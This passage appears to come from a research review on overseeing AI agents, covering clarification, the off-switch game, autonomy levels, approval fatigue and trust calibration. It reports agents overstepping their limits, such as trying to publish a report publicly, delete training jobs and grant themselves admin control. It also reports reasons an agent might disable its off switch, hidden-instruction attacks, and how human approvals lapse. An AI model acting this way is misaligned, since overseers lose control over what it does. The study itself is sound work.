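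In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent similarly asks a question only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools.

An agent's rate of asking is a poor measure of its judgement. If half of all instructions are vague, an agent that always asks will ask about every vague one but make the right choice only half the time. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports that its trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and also that it chose correctly between asking and answering for 83.95% of all instructions. Because the second figure is lower, the agent must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear instructions.

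*LHAW* (2026) measured how much asking questions helped models on long tasks with missing information. On a set of software tasks, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points to 91%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score without questions, at 79%, and gained nothing from asking. On a set of workplace tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials but gained more per question than any other model on any set of tasks.

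What the agent asks about matters too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions. Information about the error the user wanted fixed had the strongest association with success, followed by details of the implementation and the computing environment. Abstract statements of the goal contributed less. In this study, the agent asked all its questions before starting, and a simulated user answered them. On a long task, however, many ambiguities appear only after the work has begun, and a real user may be in a meeting when the question arrives.

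### Why an agent might accept being stopped

Answers to its questions help an agent finish its task, but an agent built only to complete the task has a reason to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to let itself be stopped.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that has value U to a person. Only the person knows U. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait for her to either let it continue or switch it off.

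Suppose the action is worth 10 points with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 1 point on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action only when it is good for her, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. The robot therefore gains an average of 6 points by leaving the off switch alone. This is less than the gain from asking about Cambridge, because she can only stop the bad action, not replace it with the right one.

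In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's belief about U, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of value U. With a rational person, Δ is never negative. If the robot is certain that the action is good, Δ is zero, because her decision can't tell it anything. A robot that treats being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, has no reason to wait either.

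Human error weakens the robot's incentive to wait. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e, which beats acting if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. If the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, the limit falls to about 10%. A more confident robot therefore has reason to act without waiting at a lower rate of human error.

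Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π′ is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices follow her interests. The second is what her interventions would cost if they had nothing to do with the action's value. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny, and the paper considers it irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

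In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

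The basic game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, but in long tasks she often doesn't. A rational person who sees only a request to delete 4,000 files will probably refuse, even if the agent has already checked that there is a backup. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players with incomplete information. In the files example, the agent's best response is to show her the backup, since bypassing her would also remove the protection her approval provides when there is no backup.

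Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their game is also limited because the robot learns about U only from the person's decision. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The game describes conditions under which accepting correction is rational, but today's language-model agents don't compute Δ, so developers still have to test whether their agents accept correction.

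### Plans and guards in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research system from Microsoft that combines plans, questions, approvals and stops. A lead agent drafts a plan as a list of steps in plain English, and the user edits it and presses a button to accept it. Other agents then browse the web, write code or handle files. The user can pause the work at any time and take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus.

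In Mozannar and colleagues' system, the lead agent treats the user as another member of the team and can assign steps to them. It has a short written instruction to ask for help only when it needs clarification or the other agents are stuck. The researchers chose the wording by trying out the system, because no dataset records the right moments to interrupt someone. Learning to defer is easier in this respect because each prediction can be checked against the correct answer.

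Approvals depend on whether the system can undo an action. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model judges each click. Of the factors in the ask-or-act rule, this guard accounts for how large a loss could be but not how likely the agent is to be wrong.

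In one test, the system solved 30.3% of 162 general research questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, played by the language model GPT-4o, which had a human-written plan for each question. The system asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Most of the gain may have come from the simulated user's final answers rather than from the system's requests for help. The simulated user gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the system had none, and the written plans often contained the answer. This could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 extra points.

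Twelve people also used the system for an hour each, ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium tickets at the same time. Many edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Several wanted more clarifying questions, and two preferred to get them all at once. Some found it difficult to return to a task, and one said it was hard to catch up after missing a point in the work. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

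### Levels of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by what the user does, whereas the ten-step automation scale describes what the machine does. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

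| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | collaborator | shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | consultant | gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | approver | decides only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | observer | monitors the agent |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating an agent's level of autonomy.

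The labels can be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues. In that scale, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A single level also describes long tasks badly because the user's role can change during the task. For example, a Magentic-UI user is a collaborator during planning and often only an approver at the payment page.

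*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's impact and oversight by inspecting the code that runs it, which avoids the cost and risk of having the agent perform tasks. This inspection can show that the agent asks for approval before a payment, but not whether anyone reads the request.

### How people supervise coding agents

The largest body of field data comes from Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could choose to have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 chose it in more than 40%.

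Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action can refuse one without interrupting. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and people who disliked the agent probably left before their 750th session. The data also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

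Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have answered questions the agent should have asked.

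The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and estimates that people make about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. When the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each instruction led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices. Verified success was also about twice as common for experts.

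Claude made these classifications from transcripts, so it may have rated some users as experts partly because their sessions went well. The estimate also gives every decision equal weight, and it treats the choice of a command as execution even if that command wipes a database.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requested actions are safe and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them.

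The company therefore planted a test case in the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

In the off-switch example, the value of waiting falls from 7 points to 7 − 0.864 × 6, or about 1.8, if the person allows every good action but stops only 13.6% of bad ones. After 50 requests, the value would be 1.3 points, compared with 1 if the agent acted without her. If each approval takes attention worth even one point, the agent would do better without asking.

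Auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%. The program's advantage is large, but the article doesn't report how many safe commands it blocked by mistake, and a program that blocked every command would also have caught all 1,053. The testers were also working on a study's code, where a mistake couldn't harm them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets its agent run for longer. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and in an October update it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

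People seem to examine plans much more closely. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Many of these rejections probably reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. Reviewing one plan also takes less effort than reviewing 50 commands. But a plan can't list the actions an agent will try when something goes wrong, so some checks have to happen during the work.

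Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, and should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Its experiment supports the argument against requiring approval for every action. The argument for focusing on monitoring and intervention needs its own test, such as having an agent make a dangerous mistake during a long run and measuring how many experienced users stop it in time.

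### Actions beyond the authorised task

The models of authority described so far assume that an agent does only what someone has authorised. In 2026, Anthropic described three cases in which its own agents tried to go further:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, the agent tried to end processes across a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
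- After a request for read-only access to billing information, the agent tried to grant full administrative control.

Auto mode blocked all three. The company chose these cases to promote the feature, so they don't show how often such attempts occur or how many succeed. They do show that an agent can depart from a clear instruction, as in the billing case. In the first case, the agent was still trying to deliver the report, but it ignored a limit that the user had probably thought too obvious to mention.

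Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged as suspicious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages don't cover unflagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which. In a manual session, the user may have approved the harmful command, in which case a log of approvals would record it as authorised.

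An agent can also exceed its authority by obeying someone who has no authority over it, such as the writer of a web page with hidden instructions. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, no such attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without extra checks, so the test provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode added.

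A model of a delegated task should therefore represent what the user has authorised separately from what the system allows. Telling an agent not to change the billing settings makes a change less likely, while giving it an account without permission to edit them prevents it from changing them directly. Designers can't remove every unnecessary permission, because an agent that is allowed to do only what someone foresaw will fail at the first unexpected obstacle. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Given how the testers performed, these reviews should cover few enough actions for a person to check each one properly.

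## How awareness, trust and control affect one another

The testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands refused dangerous ones less often after 50 harmless requests than they had at first. A loop connecting trust, awareness and control is a more likely explanation than a change in authority, because the testers had the authority to refuse throughout.

For example, an officer on a cargo ship at night might use software that steers around other vessels. If the software makes no mistakes for weeks, she trusts it more, so she looks at the radar less often and knows less about the traffic around her. If the software then hands control back to her in a crowded strait, her knowledge of the traffic is out of date and she is more likely to turn the wrong way. A near miss may lower her trust and make her watch the radar again, or it may convince her that she steers worse than the software and so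 lead her to leave even more to it.

Control also affects awareness directly. An officer who steers has to look where the ship is going, however much she trusts the software. Each of these links needs its own evidence, because a poor takeover could also result from lost skill or a confusing display.

### Out of the loop

In human factors, an operator is "out of the loop" when a machine does the work and she no longer takes an active part. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they kept.

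Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people were following decisions instead of making them. They also listed complacency, lapses in vigilance and changes in the feedback people receive as possible causes. If the officer's problem is a lack of feedback, a better radar display may be enough, but if it is passivity, she needs to make some of the decisions herself.

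The experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the second remedy. When a computer found and identified a target but the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation.

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of a given stage of the work, or takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to +1 that is positive when a measure rises with the degree of automation.

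| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work but made recovery from a breakdown worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

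The result for awareness is less certain. Awareness fell with more automation in five studies, showed no effect in four and rose in two. One of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), was an experiment with 30 people. The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as evidence of lost awareness, so using that measure to explain why people handle automation failures badly is partly circular.

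The damage seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The average tau for recovery across this boundary was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments that crossed it measured recovery, so the size of that figure means little. Its negative direction fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because choosing an action is the part that keeps a person mentally active.

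Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the power-plant experiments on transparency, accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. Their doubt is partly justified, because most of the experiments used students, who lacked the training, colleagues and alarms that a ship's officer has. This is a reason to test the effect on real ships' bridges, though it does not suggest that the effect would disappear there.

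### Trust, attention and complacency

The first link in the loop is the effect of trust on attention. Lee found that plant operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, and the National Academies committee holds that trust directly affects how people allocate attention and therefore what they know. The committee adds that people's beliefs about how much they need to know determine which information they look for. So an officer with only moderate trust may still ignore the radar if she thinks watching it isn't her job.

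Cars provide the most data on attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise it at all times. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things when the automation was on. Mental workload did not differ significantly between partially automated and manual driving, so there is little sign that drivers looked away because supervising was easier than driving.

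The meta-analysis measured gaze, not trust. Some of the individual studies give indirect evidence of trust, because drivers who have used a system for longer have had more time to learn to trust it. In two of them, drivers with experience of partial automation paid more attention to side tasks while it was on. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle, the average glance away from the road lengthened towards the end of the drive with automation but not without it. However, Cooper and colleagues followed 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found no difference between automated and manual driving in how often they handled phones or other objects.

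Growing trust would explain longer glances away from the road, but so would boredom or greater skill at judging when it is safe to look away. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving drivers different information about the car's reliability while keeping its behaviour the same. The same drivers would then need to report their trust, wear an eye tracker, answer questions about the road and take over driving. If the information changed trust but not gaze, the first link in the loop, from trust to gaze, would be in doubt.

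Researchers often call people complacent when they monitor a highly reliable machine too little. How little is too little is hard to judge, because watching one thing means neglecting another. Suppose the officer makes the right steering decision 90% of the time if she watches the radar, and the software makes it 80% of the time. Watching the radar also lowers her chance of handling a distress call correctly from 95% to 80%. If both tasks matter equally, she does better to leave the steering to the software (0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75) than to watch the radar (0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70). The National Academies committee cites Chiou and Lee, who likewise argue that relying on an AI system can free a person for something more important, even if the system is worse at the task than she is.

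A researcher therefore cannot diagnose complacency just from how rarely someone checks on the machine. The researcher also has to work out how often a well-informed person would check, given how often the machine fails, how much harm a failure would do and what else that person has to attend to.

### A model of trust and workload

Information that a machine shows a person to adjust their trust can also add to their workload, and a machine that estimates only trust will not account for this. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) therefore models both trust and workload as hidden quantities in a POMDP. The machine uses its estimates of both to decide how much information to show.

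In their simulation, a person searches 15 buildings per mission and has to finish as quickly as possible. Before each building, a robot reports whether it has detected gunmen and recommends light or heavy armour. Searching takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour adds 20 seconds. Half the buildings contain gunmen, and the robot is right 70% of the time, which participants weren't told.

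| Part of the model | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | trust low or high; workload low or high |
| Action: recommendation | light or heavy armour |
| Action: last experience | the robot was right or wrong last time |
| Action: transparency | low, medium or high |
| Observation | whether the person agrees, and how long she takes |

The model has four hidden states and twelve actions, but the robot can choose only the transparency. At the low setting, the robot shows the report and the recommendation. The medium setting adds a bar with the sensor's reading of the danger, and the high setting also adds seven thermal images from inside the building.

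The extra information matters because a recommendation of light armour is useless on its own in this task. When the robot recommends it, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person who knew only the robot's accuracy and its recommendation should therefore wear heavy armour in every building. Light armour is worthwhile only when the chance of gunmen is below 20%, and the thermal images can help her find those buildings.

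Akash and colleagues fitted the model to 196 people, each of whom completed one mission at every transparency level. They had excluded 25 others who took more than about 40 seconds on at least one response, but a system working with real users could not exclude slow responders. In the fitted model, a person has an 87% probability of starting with high trust and a 69% probability of starting with high workload. Average response times are about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

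High transparency was usually the setting most likely to turn high trust into low trust. This drop in trust can be an improvement, since someone who sees an armed figure in a thermal image has good reason to reject a recommendation of light armour. High transparency was also the most likely to keep workload high. Medium transparency often relieved high workload better than low transparency did, perhaps because people with very little information struggled to decide.

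"Trust" has a narrow meaning here. A person with high trust agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and one with low trust disagrees 99.7% of the time. If the robot initially estimates an 87% probability that the person has high trust, a single disagreement lowers that to about 13% under Bayes' rule, ignoring any change in trust during that step. The hidden trust state is therefore close to a record of the person's last answer, whereas a trust rating would usually change more gradually. The researchers did not compare the hidden state with trust ratings.

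To choose the transparency, the robot minimises

ζ × expected search time + (1 − ζ) × expected response time,

where the weight ζ lies between 0 and 1. When ζ is 0.50, a second of thinking counts as much as a second of searching, and the robot never uses high transparency. When ζ is 0.91 or 0.95, search time counts about 10 or 19 times as much, and the robot shows the thermal images when it is nearly certain that trust is high. The planning method takes the same shortcut as hindsight optimization, so the robot never shows something just to learn about the person.

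Akash and colleagues tested the three policies on new participants, 100 in one study and 97 in another. The adaptive policies fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both decision quality and response time. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions but took longer than with constant medium transparency.

The designer can therefore use ζ to choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. But a robot that showed the thermal images in a random third of buildings would probably also fall between the two extremes. The adaptive policies would have to beat such a random mixture to show that estimating trust and workload helped, and the study didn't include one. It also didn't test a policy that used only trust or only workload.

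The model also has no variable for what the person knows about the building, and it assumes that trust and workload don't affect each other. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a limitation. They also point out that they fitted the model to missions with constant transparency, although the policies sometimes changed transparency rapidly from one building to the next.

### Trust as a sense of control

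*Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) treats trust and control as closely related. It builds on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make those predictions come true. When someone moves her arm and it feels as she predicted, she experiences the movement as her own. The paper extends this idea to machines, and proposes that a person trusts a robot when she can confidently predict how it will respond to her, which gives her a sense of "virtual control" over it.

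On this account, trust requires feedback, because a person can't learn to predict a machine that never shows them the effect of their actions. The proposal also suggests that a machine could monitor a person's boredom as a sign that they rely on it too little, and their surprise as a sign that they rely on it too much.

Boredom and surprise are ambiguous signals. The ship's officer may be bored because she relies on the software so heavily that she has nothing to do, and a sudden change of course may surprise her even if she has been watching the radar closely. The paper reviews research and presents a conceptual model, but reports no experiment. A simple test would be to count how often the software's manoeuvres surprise the officer during a watch and check whether that count predicts a poor takeover later, after allowing for how often she looked at the radar.

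### Combining awareness, trust and authority

A small illustration with invented numbers can show how the three quantities interact. When the ship's officer is aware of the traffic, she makes the right decision 90% of the time. When she isn't, she is right 50% of the time. The software is right 80% of the time. If she is aware with probability a, her expected score is

0.9 × a + 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.4a.

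When she is aware 60% of the time, she scores 0.74, which is less than the software, so the software should decide. She would need to be aware at least 75% of the time to match it.

The software can also sound an alert, which raises her awareness to 90% but deducts 0.03 from the score for the interruption. Her score is then 0.86, or 0.83 after the deduction. This is higher than the software's 0.80, so the software should alert her and pass her the decision.

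A poor estimate of a person can do more harm than having no estimate. Suppose the software wrongly estimates that she is already 90% aware. It predicts a score of 0.86 without an alert, so it hands over without one, and the team scores 0.74. That is 0.09 below the best option and 0.06 below the score the software would have achieved with no model of her.

The alert is worthwhile only if it raises her awareness above 82.5%, because her score after the alert has to exceed 0.83 to offset the penalty for alerting her. If her awareness rises only to 80%, the net score is 0.79 and the software should keep the decision.

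Suppose her awareness now depends on her trust. Her trust is her estimate of how often the software is right, and her awareness is 1 minus half that estimate. Calibrated trust is 0.8, which gives the 60% awareness in the example. Calibrated trust can therefore leave her unready to take over, and a machine that checked only whether her trust matched its reliability would not detect this.

Her awareness also determines which of the software's mistakes she notices. If she notices a mistake only when she is aware, at 60% awareness she sees 12 of the 20 mistakes in every hundred decisions, and the software seems right 88% of the time. Her trust rises to 0.88 and her awareness drops to 56%, so she misses slightly more mistakes. The process settles where

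trust = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − trust / 2),

which gives trust of about 0.89, awareness of about 56% and a score of 0.72 without an alert. She has overestimated the software although she fairly counted every mistake she saw.

With these numbers the loop is weak. Raising trust by 0.1 hides only another 0.01 of mistakes, so trust settles quickly instead of climbing towards 1. An effective alert also offsets most of the loss in awareness. In the first case it removed three quarters of the gap between her awareness and 100%. If it does so again, awareness rises from 56% to 89% and the net score is 0.83, almost the same as before.

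The result changes if high trust makes her respond less to the alert. If the alert removes only half the gap, her awareness reaches 78% and the net score falls to 0.78, so the software should keep the decision. In this example, a designer would gain more from learning how trust affects her response to alerts than from estimating her awareness before the alert very precisely.

### Testing a two-way model

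In this example, most of the software's gain comes from alerting the officer rather than from modelling her. Suppose her awareness is 90% half the time and 30% the other half. Software that always alerts her before handing over scores 0.83 without estimating her awareness. With a perfect estimate, it can skip the alert when she is already aware, and it then averages (0.86 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.845, a gain of only 0.015.

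An imperfect estimate may lose that gain, because a silent handover at 30% awareness scores only 0.62. If the software identifies her state correctly with probability q, whichever state she is in, its average score is 0.725 + 0.12q. The software beats the simple rule only if q is above 87.5%, which would be hard to reach given how weakly gaze predicted awareness among anaesthetists. Estimating awareness becomes more valuable when alerts lower the score more. If each alert lowers it by 0.10, the best simple rule is to let the software decide, which scores 0.80, while software with a perfect estimate scores 0.83.

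A test of a two-way model should therefore compare it with good simple rules and include an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. The ship test would need four versions: one in which neither side gets information about the other, one in which only the officer sees the software's plans and limits, one in which only the software estimates her awareness and trust, and one with both. The two-way version has to beat both one-way versions. All four should have the same alerts and the same amount of information on the screen, or the comparison will partly measure differences in those.

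Many trust models can't yet be tested this way. Vinanzi and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and colleagues, which found that researchers seldom use trust models to influence a robot's behaviour during an interaction. If a robot behaves the same with and without its trust estimate, removing the estimate can't change the team's results.

Researchers should test the model on people whose data they did not use to build it. The test should also last long enough for the loop to develop. An officer on her first day with new software will probably watch it closely, so a one-hour experiment may show no need for an awareness model that would be useful six months later. Long studies are feasible, since some of the driving studies in Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis recorded people for up to a year or more, although they compared driving modes rather than models of the driver.

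Researchers need to measure outcomes as well as ratings. The National Academies committee cites conflicting results which show that calibrated trust alone isn't sufficient for better joint performance. One reason is that the person and the machine may succeed and fail in the same cases. If the officer and the software both misjudge small fishing boats and get everything else right, a better trust rating would not change the number of collisions, because it makes no difference which of them she trusts.

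Several earlier experiments meet part of this standard.

| Study | What the researchers compared | People | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | planning with and without an estimate of human trust | 201 online and 20 with a real robot | the robots also took the objects in a different order |
| Zhang and colleagues | an agent with and without a model of its partner, under four messaging arrangements | 68 | the agent updated its model slowly |
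| Akash and colleagues | adaptive and constant transparency | 100 and 97 | no version with only trust or only workload |
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | a two-way trust model and two models of human trust | 284, for human trust only | machine trust tested only in simulation, with no team outcome |

Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest to the four-version test, because it varied the agent's model of the person separately from who could send messages. It measured both scores and ratings, but the agent's model of the person reliably improved only the ratings. The kitchen game didn't require either partner to take over after a long period of watching, so it couldn't show whether a two-way model helps with the out-of-the-loop problem. An experiment would probably need to run for weeks before a ship's officer stopped looking at the radar, and none of the four studies followed people for that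 long.
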